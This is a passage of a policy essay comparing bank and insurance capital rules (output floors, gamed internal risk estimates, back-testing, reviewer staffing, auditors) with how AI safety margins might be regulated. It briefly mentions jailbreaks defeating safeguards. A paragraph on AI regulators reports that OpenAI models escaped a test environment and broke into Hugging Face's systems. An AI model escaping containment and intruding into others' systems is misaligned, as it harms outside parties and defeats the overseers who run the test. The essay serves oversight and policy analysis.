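E can also be read as the probability that the safeguards fail completely. If they otherwise work as designed, the harm counted equals the expected harm. A universal jailbreak that spreads online comes close to complete failure. But an average can obscure how bad a rare disaster would be. In the first row of the table, $18.5 million is the average of a 95 percent chance of $10 million and a 5 percent chance of $180 million. For harms measured in lives, a regulator might also want a limit on the worse outcome.

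The 5 percent minimum limits how far safeguards can reduce the counted harm. If an AI model could do $100 billion of damage without safeguards, its counted harm could never fall below $5 billion. Safeguards alone could then never justify releasing the most dangerous AI models. That may be right while nobody can show that a safeguard fails less than one time in 20, but a regulator would have to revise the minimum if the evidence improved.

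The comparison with hedging has an important limit, because attackers look for gaps in a safeguard and tell each other when they find one, whereas financial markets move without regard to any one insurer's hedges. An insurer learns something from 12 ordinary months, but a developer whose safeguards held that long may only have been lucky in who attacked them. An AI regulator should therefore give little weight to a record without incidents and raise E as soon as someone publishes a working method of attack.

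### When the floor becomes the rule

Critics argue that floors gradually replace the risk models above them. *Basel III output floor set to bind 24% of banks* reports the Basel Committee's projection that the output floor will set the requirement for almost a quarter of banks by 2028, up from 6 percent at the end of 2021. The share may be higher among banks that use their own models, because the floor can never affect a bank that uses only the standard formulas. In term life insurance, the formula floor already set the requirement in most of Rudolph's calculations.

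The invented example has the same problem. An 80 percent floor sets the margin for the first two AI models, so the developer's risk model does not affect either decision. A plain formula of 20 points would have given the same two results.

A binding floor also changes firms' incentives. Suppose a bank is choosing between two $100 loans. The standard formula assigns them risk weights of 100 and 50 percent, but the bank's own, accurate model assigns them 20 and 45 percent.

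| | Added to RWA when the bank's risk model sets the requirement | Added to RWA when the floor sets it |
|---|---|---|
| First loan | $20 | $72.50 |
| Second loan | $45 | $36.25 |

Once the floor binds, the bank needs less capital for the second loan, even though that loan is more than twice as risky. An AI developer at the floor would face a similar distortion. Better elicitation tests might show that its margin should be 11 points instead of 17, but it must keep 20 in either case, so it gains nothing from paying for the tests.

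Supporters can reply that a regulator should set the floor low enough to catch only unusually optimistic firms. In the example, a 50 percent floor would still stop the second AI model and would let the developer's own figure apply to the first. The regulator could then track how often the floor binds. If it binds for almost every developer, either the floor is too high or the whole industry is too optimistic. The frequency alone can't show which, but it can help the regulator decide what to investigate.

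This objection applies less to the error factor, because better evidence always earns more credit until E reaches its minimum. The error factor is therefore a better template for AI regulation where someone can measure the quality of the evidence. The floor is more useful where nobody can, because it needs only a number that the developer doesn't control.

### The cost of two calculations

The largest US banks currently calculate their risk-weighted assets twice, once with standard formulas and once with their own risk models, which costs more than using one method. The United States is about to end this requirement. In March 2026 regulators proposed a single calculation for banks with at least $700 billion in assets, with standard methods for credit risk, according to Orrick's *Federal banking regulators propose updates to modernize regulatory capital framework* (2026). The Federal Reserve's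 *Fact Sheet on Proposals* (2026) says the change would streamline the requirements, and the OCC (2026), one of the three agencies behind the proposal, lists reduced complexity among its aims. The rules are not yet final, but the Federal Reserve was preparing to finalise them at the start of December, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

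The proposal partly supports the critics. Regulators with large staffs and decades of bank data decided that two sets of ratios were not worth the trouble, and they kept the formula for ordinary lending. But Mondaq's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* reports that the proposal rejects the output floor for market risk, the risk of losses from price movements. The article also says other countries might respond by relaxing their own rules.

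A second calculation would probably cost less in AI than in banking. A bank must classify every loan under two sets of rules, while a developer that has run a prescribed test needs only one more number to compare its result with a floor. Most of the expense is in testing the AI model and defending the risk model, and the EU Code already requires developers to do both in some form.

The regulator would do more of the extra work. It would have to keep the danger line, the standard margin, the floor percentage and the test conditions up to date for AI models that change within months, and also review each developer's risk model. If it took as long to update its rules as US insurance regulators took to replace their scenario generator, the floor would be outdated and the regulator would have no time to check the risk models.

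## Will firms game their own estimates?

When a firm's own risk model sets its requirement, the firm gains from a low estimate. Firms game formulas too, as life insurers did with captive reinsurers, but they usually have to restructure something to do it, while a firm that supplies the estimate only has to choose assumptions that lower it. Banks offer the best evidence on how often firms choose assumptions this way, because they have reported their estimates to supervisors for decades and those estimates can eventually be checked against the results of their loans and trades.

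### How a bank's estimates set its capital

For loans, the central estimate is the probability of default, the chance that a borrower will fail to repay within the next year. Under the standard approach in Basel II, an unsecured loan to a company without an outside credit rating has a risk weight of 100 percent. The bank must hold capital equal to 8 percent of the weighted amount, or €8 for a €100 loan. Under the internal ratings approach, a prescribed formula converts the bank's own estimate of the probability of default into the risk weight. An estimate of 0.38 percent gives a weight of 65 percent and capital of about €5.20. Required capital rises fastest with the estimate for the safest borrowers, so lowering a low estimate reduces capital far more than lowering a high one by the same amount.

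For trading, the usual estimate has been value-at-risk, a loss that the bank expects to exceed rarely, typically on one trading day in 100. The bank calculates this figure for a ten-day period and multiplies it to get its capital requirement. Under the rules that researchers studied, the multiplier was 3 if the bank's losses had exceeded its own figure no more than four times in the past year, and it rose in steps to 4 if they had done so ten or more times. An accurate risk model produces two or three of these "exceptions" in a year of about 250 trading days, so the rule allows for some bad luck.

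This penalty is weak, as an invented example shows. A bank's accurate value-at-risk is $100 million, so it should hold $300 million. It understates all its figures by a quarter, reports $75 million and holds $225 million. If its daily results follow a bell curve, losses will exceed the understated figure on about 4 percent of days, or ten times a year. That raises the multiplier from 3 to 4, so the bank must hold 4 × $75 million, or $300 million, the amount it should have held from the start. Until then it has saved $75 million of capital, and if markets stay calm, nobody may find out. Because the multiplier only restores the correct requirement, any real deterrent has to come from the closer scrutiny and compliance costs that begin at the fifth exception.

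### German banks and the same borrowers

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, compared what German banks reported about the same companies under the two approaches. Of the 1,603 banks in their sample, 45 large ones applied to use internal ratings after the rules changed in 2007. Supervisors approved these banks' risk models one portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank's capital requirements depended on its own estimates for some loans but not for others. The bank reported default probabilities for both.

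Two banks lending to the same company in the same year should report roughly the same probability of default, because it depends on the company and not on the loan. But between 2008 and 2012, banks reported probabilities 22 to 29 percent lower when their capital requirements depended on the estimate. For a typical loan, the lower estimate cut the capital requirement by about an eighth to a sixth.

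The companies were no safer. For loans under internal ratings, banks reported an average default probability of 1.8 percent, but between 2.1 and 3.0 percent of the loans defaulted each year. For their other loans, the same banks reported an average of 2.6 percent, and between 1.9 and 2.6 percent defaulted. Supervisors did not see the interest rates, which averaged 8.8 percent on the loans the banks reported as safer and 7.9 percent on the others. The higher rate suggests that the banks knew about the risk.

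The shortfall was largest among the loans that looked safest. The table divides the loans under internal ratings into four equal groups and shows the capital for €100 of unsecured lending.

| Reported default probability | Actual default rate as a multiple of the reported one | Capital at the reported probability | Capital at the actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
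| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

An earlier version of the study, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2016), put the overall gap between predicted and actual default rates at 0.5 to 1 percentage points. In the safest group, a gap of about half a point was enough to more than triple the capital needed. Across all four groups, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital, an increase of 76 percent over what they held.

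Honest error would not explain the pattern well. Banks with less capital to spare reported lower probabilities of default for the same company in the same year, and so did banks that depended more on lending for their income. The approved risk models were slightly better than those still awaiting approval at telling good borrowers from bad ones, but their estimates of the overall level of risk were too low. This suggests that a firm's model could be used to rank the dangers while the regulator sets the level.

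The banks rarely seem to have re-marked old loans, as the reported probability of default hardly changed when an existing loan moved to the new regime. The worst underestimates were on loans made in the year after the reform, for which supervisors had no earlier figure to compare. Loan officers can leave out unfavourable information that is hard to verify, such as doubts about a company's management, without changing the approved risk model. Behn and colleagues stress that their study is not about outright fraud.

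Banks may also underestimate risk without meaning to. When they compete for a borrower, the most optimistic bank tends to win the loan, so the risk estimates on the books will be too low even if every bank is sincere. The evidence doesn't rule this out, though the interest rates banks charge suggest it isn't the full explanation. The distinction matters less to a supervisor than it seems, because the bank holds too little capital in either case.

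Supervisors missed the bias because they had hundreds of risk models to check and examined each one separately, which left too few defaults in each sample to prove it. The researchers found it by pooling almost 238,000 observations of loans from all the banks. They conclude that simpler rules allowing less discretion could work better. But they did not weigh the loss of safety against the extra lending that the reform produced, about 9 percent more from the banks that adopted it.

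### Trading desks under pressure

Trading gives a sharper test than lending because a bank estimates its potential losses in advance and the actual results are known within days. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) uses value-at-risk figures and exceptions (days when losses exceeded those figures) from large banks in the United States, Europe and Canada for 2002 to 2013. An accurate risk model should produce exceptions at the same rate whether the bank takes large or small risks, so too many exceptions indicate that the bank underestimated its risk, not simply that it took large risks.

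Banks averaged 0.54 exceptions per quarter, slightly below the expected 0.63, but the rate rose from 0.09 before the financial crisis to 1.52 in 2007 to 2009. For most of the period, then, banks reported more risk than they turned out to face, but they underestimated it during the crisis, when accurate estimates mattered most.

Part of that failure was surely surprise, since nobody's risk model predicted the 2008 crisis. To separate surprise from gaming, Begley and colleagues looked at what happened after a bank's equity capital fell, controlling for each bank's usual accuracy and for conditions affecting all banks in that quarter. A fall of one standard deviation led to 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter, more than twice the average. The effect was stronger at banks with large trading businesses. It was also stronger after poor returns on a bank's shares and when the financial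 system was under stress. At those times new capital was hardest to raise, so banks had the most to gain from a low estimate.

A bank with four exceptions has a strong reason to avoid a fifth, but a bank with five already faces much of the added scrutiny and has less to lose from another. Banks just above the five-exception threshold had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just below it. The quality of a risk model is unlikely to change abruptly at the fifth exception, so incentives are the better explanation.

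A bank can lower its risk estimate without obviously breaking a rule. In *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova recorded the methods that 17 of the largest banks disclosed between 2002 and 2019, and found that three permitted choices had measurable effects.

| Choice open to the bank | More cautious option in practice | Effect on estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| How to generate possible losses | Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many random scenarios, instead of replaying past market days | 10% higher |
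| How to get a ten-day figure | Multiply a one-day figure by √10 instead of modelling ten days directly | 13% higher |
| How much history to use | More than the required one year | 50% higher |

A bank can defend any of these options on technical grounds. Estimating losses by replaying past market movements is simpler and needs no assumption about how losses are distributed, but it gives low estimates if the past year was calm. Banks with little equity were on average 30 percent less likely to make the cautious choices. Outside turbulent periods, the lower estimates did not lead to frequent exceptions (days when losses exceeded the estimate), so the multiplier that raises capital requirements after repeated exceptions did little to discourage them.

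Those figures come from a draft. The final version, *Strategic Risk Modelling by Banks* (Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova, 2026), keeps the main findings and adds that banks using a softer simulation method had more market risk but reported less. All three trading results rest on a small group of very large banks that chose their own methods, so some of the differences may reflect the banks' businesses rather than gaming. Still, the loan and trading studies used different data, and both found that banks' estimates were lowest where a low estimate was most valuable.

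### When closer monitoring reduces what a firm knows

*Regulating a Model* (Leitner and Yilmaz, 2017) shows in theory how requiring a bank to disclose every risk model it has built, an obvious remedy for gaming, can backfire. A bank that expects the regulator to see everything may avoid learning things the regulator could use against it.

In their example, a bank has $1 of debt, $1 of cash and some other assets. It could spend the cash on a project that pays either $2 or nothing. The project is bad in three of four equally likely situations and good in the fourth, and a regulator would allow it only when its expected profit is positive.

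| Situation | Chance of success | Value of other assets | Expected profit of the project | Gain to shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $0.30 | −$0.80 | −$0.17 |
| 2 | 40% | $0.30 | −$0.20 | $0.22 |
| 3 | 40% | $0.80 | −$0.20 | −$0.08 |
| 4 | 80% | $1.00 | $0.60 | $0.60 |

Shareholders like the bad project in situation 2 because lenders would bear much of the loss. In situation 3 the bank has more assets of its own to lose, so shareholders would rather not take the project.

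The bank can build a precise risk model that identifies the situation, or a crude one that only distinguishes situation 1 from the rest. If the regulator sees everything, a bank with the precise model can invest only in situation 4. With the crude model, the regulator can't tell situations 2, 3 and 4 apart, and it allows the project in all three because it is profitable on average across them. This raises shareholders' expected gain from 15 cents to 18.5, so the bank builds only the crude model. The project's expected value to everyone is then 5 cents.

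If the regulator does not look for a second risk model, the bank builds a crude one and a precise one, shows the regulator the crude one, and privately uses the precise one to avoid situation 3. The expected value to everyone rises to 10 cents. The best possible result is 15 cents, which the regulator can get by monitoring fully if the bank owes only $0.80. With less debt, shareholders gain less from gambling with lenders' money, so the bank wants the precise risk model even though the regulator will see it.

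Leitner and Yilmaz conclude that full monitoring is best when a firm gains either a great deal or very little from knowing its own risk, and that looser monitoring can be better when the gain is moderate. They also find that a firm produces more information when public risk models are more informative. In their model, however, the regulator cannot tell the bank which risk model to build. An AI regulator could require a minimum set of tests, so that developers could not choose to stay ignorant of what those tests measure. But a developer that must hand over every result may still decide against an exploratory test that nobody has thought to require and that it has no commercial reason to run.

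### The US proposal to drop most internal models

The US banking agencies' March 2026 proposal, described in Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026), would end the largest banks' double calculation and stop them from using their own models for credit risk and operational risk, while still allowing approved models for trading. Capital for operational risk would depend only on the volume of a bank's business. A 2023 version of the proposal would have raised the charge for banks with a bad record of losses, but the new one would not. Banks therefore couldn't lower their capital requirement by manipulating their loss data, but a bank with repeated frauds would hold the same capital for operational risk as a clean bank of the same size and type.

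Banks would use a standard method for trading by default. A bank could use its own risk model for a trading desk only if its supervisor approved and the model passed two tests. One compares the model's results with the profits and losses the desk reports, and the other back-tests the model against past losses. A desk that failed badly would return to the standard method, which usually requires more capital, but for the first three years a desk would not have to switch because it failed the profit-and-loss test. Orrick adds that the proposal replaces value-at-risk with expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days, which is similar to the average that life insurers take over their worst scenarios.

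The split fits the evidence on what regulators can check. A trading desk produces a result every day, whereas loans take years to default and large operational losses are rare. But besides limiting gaming, the agencies wanted to avoid the uncertainty and volatility they associated with model-based methods, and they also dropped the output floor. The Fed estimated that, together with changes to stress tests, the package would cut the largest banks' core capital requirements by 4.8 percent.

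Banks would still use their own judgment in lending. Loans to "investment grade" companies would get a risk weight of 65 percent instead of 100, and each bank would use its own rating system to decide which companies qualify. Classifying a $100 loan as investment grade would reduce the required capital by $2.80. Under internal ratings, a bank gains from every small reduction in its estimates, but here it would gain only by moving a company across one boundary, so supervisors would know to check the ratings near it.

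In May, Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) pointed out in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* that the proposal set no deadline for banks to comply, which would make it hard for banks' risk teams to get the resources to prepare. The comment period ended on 18 June. On 1 December Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that she expected the rules to be final by the end of the year (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*). The Fed's board is due to vote on 10 December (Gayed, 2026, *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*).

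### What an AI developer can choose

AI developers have more discretion than banks do. A bank chooses its assumptions, but the regulator defines default, fixes the 99 percent level and supplies the formula. A developer can choose how hard to test, what to compare the results with, and where to set the threshold.

Elicitation effort is the nearest counterpart to a bank's choice of simulation method. The developer decides how many tokens and attempts the AI model gets, which tools it can use, and how long skilled staff spend improving its performance. On two benchmarks, the larger token budget that McFadyen and colleagues tried raised scores by about four times as many points as the trimmed allowance for weak elicitation in the invented example. If a developer tested with the smaller budget, its report would still be accurate.

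Banks' interest rates suggest a way to catch this. A developer measures its AI models for customers as well as for regulators, and it wants the scores it shows customers to be high. If it advertises a result from a large token budget but reports a safety result from a small one, the gap would show that it knew how to get more out of the model. A regulator could ask for the settings behind both. Dangerous abilities don't always have a commercial counterpart, but hacking is close to software engineering, and much of the knowledge behind biological weapons is close to ordinary laboratory science.

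The second freedom concerns marginal risk, the harm that an AI model adds to the harm people could already do without it. Anterola and colleagues calculate harm with and without help from AI, using the harm without AI as the baseline. A developer can set that baseline at several levels. In an invented example, criminals attempt 1,000 attacks a year and each success does $1 million of harm. With the new AI model, 30 percent of attempts succeed, and the regulator accepts up to $100 million of added harm.

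| Baseline | Success rate without the new AI model | Added harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search and textbooks | 10% | $200 million | Fails |
| AI models public at the start of the year | 25% | $50 million | Passes |
| A rival's AI model released last week | 29% | $10 million | Passes |

The calculation for the last row is not dishonest, because withholding the new AI model prevents little harm if criminals can already use the rival's. But if every developer counts its rivals' AI models in the baseline, the baseline rises with every release and nobody is responsible for the total harm. For example, four AI models in a row could each raise the success rate by 5 points, from 10 percent to 30 percent overall. Each would pass with $50 million of added harm, although together they added $200 million.

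A regulator could stop the drift by prescribing a dated baseline, such as the tools available before a given year, and requiring a second figure against current tools. The first figure would show how dangerous the technology has become, and the second would show how much one release changes matters. The baseline would be one of the easier inputs to prescribe, since it fixes the comparison and leaves the developer's risk model alone. Under its current policy, Anthropic considers whether small teams would become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm, which it can't judge without a baseline. The baseline also matters in experiments that compare people with and without an AI model. If the group without the model gets more time, better search tools or more skilled members, the model will seem to add less.

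Developers can also leave dangers out of their estimates. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. Misuse is hard to anticipate because a frontier model's abilities depend on prompts, tools and the software around it, and methods for doing so remain immature. A bank must estimate a default probability for every loan on its books, but a developer's estimate excludes any route to harm the developer never listed, and such an omission is harder to notice than a low number.

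### Rewriting the threshold

Unlike a bank, which cannot amend a capital test it fails, a developer with a voluntary framework can change its own test. Anthropic did this when it dropped its sixfold buffer and weakened its commitment to pause. Some revisions are legitimate. Keeping a buffer that nobody could measure, for example, would not have made anyone safer.

The timing of revisions helps to tell learning from gaming. In standard risk management, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk before it identifies and analyses the risks. A developer that changes a threshold after seeing a new AI model's results reverses that order, even if the new threshold is better. Begley and colleagues' method suggests that steady learning should produce revisions at any time, some of which tighten the rules, while gaming should produce revisions that mostly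 loosen the rules and cluster shortly before an AI model would have failed. With about a dozen published frameworks and a few revisions of each, there are too few cases for a statistical test.

One rule would remove most of the temptation to game estimates. The thresholds that apply when a developer starts training an AI model would stay in place until that model's release, and any looser thresholds would apply only to the next model. The developer could still tighten a threshold immediately. Solvency II already places similar restrictions on insurers switching between methods.

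So far no study of AI developers provides evidence comparable to that on banks, and the opportunity to game estimates doesn't prove that firms do so. The evidence is mixed even in the nearest case, in which one of Anthropic's indicators gave 1.97 against a threshold of 2. The company's public position that it had not crossed the threshold resembles that of a bank whose exceptions stop at four. But Anthropic showed outside reviewers the evidence and changed its position within days of their report.

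### Are developers' incentives stronger than banks'?

Near a threshold, AI developers probably have a stronger incentive than banks to game their estimates. Understating risk saves a bank some capital on each loan, but it could save a developer from delaying a product that cost a great deal to train while rivals take its customers. The EU Code weakens this incentive, because a developer that reaches a risk tier can add safeguards and release the AI model anyway. But the safeguards cost money and may put off legitimate users.

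A developer has almost no reason to shade its estimates when its AI model scores far from a danger threshold. For example, a model that scores 20 against a threshold of 60 passes with any plausible safety margin. Gaming in AI should therefore concentrate in close cases, as it would at the investment-grade line in the US proposal. That makes it easier to police than gaming by banks, which can save a little on each of many thousands of loan estimates.

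A firm's circumstances also affect its incentive to game its estimates. Banks skewed their risk estimates in their own favor most when they were short of equity and the whole banking system was under strain. AI developers face similar pressure from a race in which falling a few months behind may lose them the market, and for most of them that pressure is constant. The harm from AI would also fall mainly on outsiders. A bank's shareholders lose their stake before depositors or taxpayers lose anything, but the victims of an engineered disease would have no connection to the company whose AI model helped make it.

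Some pressures discourage firms from gaming their estimates. Developers want their AI models to look capable, so weak test results would undercut their marketing. A public disaster traced to their product would hurt them badly, and the EU can fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, which goes well beyond making them return the gain. Many of their staff joined because they worry about these risks, and can object. But banks also had reputations to protect and conscientious employees, and their risk estimates still drifted down.

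Competition would produce the same bias without anyone intending it. Among developers with similar AI models, the one with the most optimistic risk estimate will release first, just as the bank most optimistic about a borrower wins the loan. The AI models in public use will tend to be those whose developers underestimated the risks. A regulator has to correct for this even if it trusts every developer, and the simplest way would be to require all of them to add a prescribed amount to their allowances.

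### What would count as back-testing

Banks' gaming came to light because their predictions could be compared with results. For AI, the result that matters most is a catastrophe, and nobody can back-test an estimate of one in ten million a year by waiting. Five years without a disaster would also be very likely if the risk were a thousand times higher. Back-testing therefore has to use the intermediate predictions that go into the margin.

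The allowance for later gains is the best candidate for checking against outcomes. A developer that scores an AI model at 48 and allows 3 points for later gains is predicting that nobody will get more than 51 out of it within the year. Someone can repeat the test a year later with the best techniques then available, and any score above 51 would count as an exception. The EU Code also requires developers to forecast when they will reach a higher tier, and those forecasts can be checked against the actual dates.

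With so few AI models, the statistics are weak but usable. Suppose a regulator asks for allowances that later results should exceed only one time in ten, and a developer has 20 predictions to check, say four dangers for each of five AI models. An honest developer would expect two such exceptions, and would have five or more only about 4 percent of the time. An optimistic developer, whose allowances were exceeded one time in four, would have five or more 59 percent of the time. A rule that acted at five exceptions would therefore catch most developers this optimistic and rarely punish an honest one. In practice the rule would be less reliable, because a single new technique can raise scores for several dangers at once, so the 20 predictions are not independent. Pooling developers, as Behn and colleagues pooled banks, would reveal an industry-wide bias sooner than reviewing each one separately.

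AI differs from banking in a way that more data cannot change. A trading desk's losses show up whether or not anyone looks for them, but an AI model's hidden abilities appear only when somebody tries to bring them out. A developer that tested half-heartedly before release could therefore retest half-heartedly afterwards and report no exceptions. The retest has to be done by people with no stake in the result, or draw on techniques that users publish. Safeguards are easier to check because outsiders who find a jailbreak often announce it.

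The penalty for failing a back-test also needs more careful design than the Basel multiplier received. Suppose a developer with five exceptions has to multiply its allowances by 1.5. Its trimmed 11 points become 16.5, which raises a later AI model's score from 48 to 64.5 and blocks its release. But the AI model that produced the exceptions is already on sale, and the developer keeps the revenue and the lead over its rivals. Like the bank in the earlier example, it has gained time without a lasting penalty. A back-test would deter trimming only if a failure also reopened the decision on the released AI model, which the EU Code already allows when new evidence undermines a developer's justification. Reopening the decision does little once an AI model's weights are public, so developers who plan to publish weights would first need to pass the back-test on their earlier AI models.

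## Do regulators have the people to review judgment?

Back-testing an AI safety margin requires someone outside the company who can repeat the developer's tests, and a regulator who can judge what a bad result means. US insurance regulators have had to find people for similar work since 2017. They share it among the companies' own actuaries, the state insurance departments, a national working group and the staff of the NAIC.

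### Who reviews a life insurer's reserves

The work begins inside the insurance company, where a named actuary submits the yearly report on principles-based reserves and the company's appointed actuary signs a yearly opinion on whether its reserves are adequate. According to the American Academy of Actuaries' 2025 webinar, the actuary who submits the report must have studied six subjects, including investments, insurance accounting and reserve law, by exam or by self-study that another qualified actuary vouches for in writing. That actuary also reports to the company's board on the results, how conservative they are and anything unusual. AI testing has no comparable profession, so a regulator can't yet ask for a qualified person's signature on a safety margin.

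An insurer's home state reviews it first. Under the NAIC's handbook, a financial analyst handles the routine review and brings in an actuary where the procedures call for one. A state that needs help can turn to the NAIC's staff actuaries, who will model an insurer's cash flows, check the tests that let a company skip part of the calculation, and verify all three reserves on a sample of its contracts.

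A state with a serious concern about a company can take the case to the national working group. The group also coordinates reviews across the states, makes targeted checks of filings under Guideline 53 and similar rules, and reports gaps in the rules to the committee that maintains the Valuation Manual. Individual states also do work for the others. Minnesota's department, for example, sends the new reports on reinsured business to each insurer's home regulator, according to Mondaq.

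California opposed the reform in 2012, but it opened an Office of Principle-Based Reserving in 2016, the year before the new method took effect. Twenty companies used the method in its first year and about 165 by 2020, according to the California Department of Insurance's *2025 Annual Report of the Insurance Commissioner* (2026). The office reviews about 130 companies and is the main reviewer for more than 90 of them. It also checks the long-term care reserves of about 50 companies a year.

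Life insurers pay for this through a levy based on the premiums they collect in California. The levy for 2025–26 totals $3,078,000, and the largest companies pay $147,500 each, according to the California Department of Insurance's *Bulletin 2026-3* (2026). If the office spent all of it on its 130 life reviews, that would be about $24,000 per review. At an assumed $250,000 a year for each specialist, including overheads, the levy would pay for about 12 people, each handling about 11 reports.

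Other states spread their experts more thinly. The Connecticut Insurance Department's *Actuarial Unit* handles principles-based reserves alongside field examinations of life, health and property insurers, long-term care and national committee work. Three of the six regulators on the 2025 webinar's programme came from California's department. The system therefore depends on a few specialists, and most of their reviews rely on what the companies submit. Even with this organisation, the specialists could not fully follow parts of many reports.

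### AI regulators in late 2026

The European Commission told the European Parliament that the EU's AI Office had more than 140 staff, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Over 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. The New York Times also reported about 40 people in the safety unit, according to Uuk's October summary of the article.

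In 2025, the chairs who drafted the European Commission's chapter on safety and security backed 100 people for the safety unit and 200 in total to implement the AI Act. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the safety and compliance units together had 71 people when enforcement began, and that the Commission expects to add about 40 posts across the two in 2027. If it fills them all, the two units will have about 111 people, slightly more than the chairs wanted for the safety unit alone. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the policy group Pour Demain's recommendation of at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose AI by 2030.

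The EU AI Office has been slow to recruit. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office had no head for its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, months after applications for the adviser's post had closed. By August 2026 it had a chief scientific adviser and a panel of 60 independent experts. The chairs advised copying the UK's AISI, which sent recruiters to California, paid technical staff far more than government usually does and hired quickly.

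Relative to the number of companies, the AI Office doesn't look badly staffed. The chairs assumed that their chapter would apply to 5 to 15 developers, so a safety unit of 40 has about three to eight people per developer, while California's office probably has one person for every 11 life reports. But reserve reviewers follow a detailed manual and assess products that change slowly, and a prescribed floor limits the damage if they miss something. The AI Office's staff have no such floor and must assess models that change within months.

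They also have to deal with incidents. In July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes the breach as a murky area for enforcement, because the Act generally exempts testing before an AI model's release. It reports that the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they have had and how they have changed their risk assessments in response. The staff who handle such an emergency are likely to be the same people who would otherwise be checking a 3-point allowance for weak elicitation.

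The chairs had also complained that nobody at the AI Office had the job of following developments at the frontier. The office has made some progress. In November it briefed its advisory forum on AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research.

Britain has experts but little for them to enforce. AISI has recruited from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and developers work with it voluntarily. In *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024) recommended making it a public body at arm's length from ministers that would continue its scientific work, but left open who should regulate. Two years later, Britain has still not decided. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026) reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants international principles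 before a dedicated AI law.

The United States has a similar split within its Commerce Department. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the department's standards agency, was set up to test AI models under voluntary agreements with developers. Export controls, which a different part of the department administers, forced Anthropic to withdraw two AI models in June. If the Center's testers found a safety margin too thin, they would not have the power to act, and the officials who could block the release might lack the skills to judge the margin.

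New York is giving its AI law to an agency with relevant experience, the Department of Financial Services, which fought principles-based reserving. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, her office announced plans for an oversight office in the department. State staff will have less to do than the EU's, because the laws in New York and California mainly require developers to publish frameworks and report incidents. The laws will therefore cost little to run, but they don't give any official the task of deciding whether a margin is wide enough.

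### Who pays a private auditor

Illinois will rely on private reviewers. Its SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Audits add skilled people without adding to the state payroll, and METR's review of Anthropic showed that outsiders can find a weakness missing from the company's public report. But METR could find it because Anthropic chose to share a private report. Auditors carrying out mandatory reviews would need a legal right to the same material.

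Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, which gives an auditor who wants to be hired again a reason to be lenient. Letting companies choose is a problem even if every auditor is honest. Suppose three equally careful auditors would set the allowance for weak elicitation at 4, 6 and 8 points, and the right figure is 6. A developer that can choose will pick the auditor who would set it at 4, so its margin will be too thin.

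Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. The researchers assigned auditors to a randomly chosen group of factories, paid the auditors from a central pool and had some of their readings rechecked. These auditors then reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. Together the new arrangements fixed much of the problem, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of payment.

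California's reserve reviews have some of the same protections. Insurers pay the levy, but the department chooses the reviewer. Under the state law published by FindLaw, an outside actuary working for the department must disclose any financial interest in the companies affected, and neither the actuary nor the actuary's firm may have helped develop the reserves under review. An AI regulator could charge developers and assign auditors in the same way. At the same assumed $250,000 a person, 60 more experts would cost $15 million a year, or $1 million from each of 15 developers. That is small compared with the $70 million that one large training run would cost at Heim and Koessler's rental price.

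Another proposal, in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, is for governments to set the outcomes they want, license private regulators to achieve them, and require companies to buy the regulators' services. Private regulators can pay their staff more than a government can and change their methods faster. But developers would still choose among competing regulators, so the government would have to repeat some of the regulators' tests to catch the lenient ones and take away their licences.

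### Insurers as private regulators

Insurers have a different reason to be strict, because they pay when a safeguard fails. An insurer can charge a riskier developer more, inspect it, attach safety conditions to a policy or refuse to cover it. But a company takes less care once someone else bears the loss, a problem known as moral hazard. Trout (2025) asks in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* when the insurer's efforts to reduce harm outweigh that effect.

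In a hypothetical example, a developer with $10 billion of assets has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $50 billion of damage. A safety measure costing $200 million a year would halve that chance, preventing an average of $250 million of damage a year, so it is worth the cost to society. But the developer can't lose more than its $10 billion, so without insurance the measure is worth only $50 million a year to it.

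| | Developer's yearly gain from the measure | Does it pay $200 million? |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $50 million | No |
| Full cover, and the premium falls when the risk falls | $250 million | Yes |
| Full cover at a flat premium | $0 | No |

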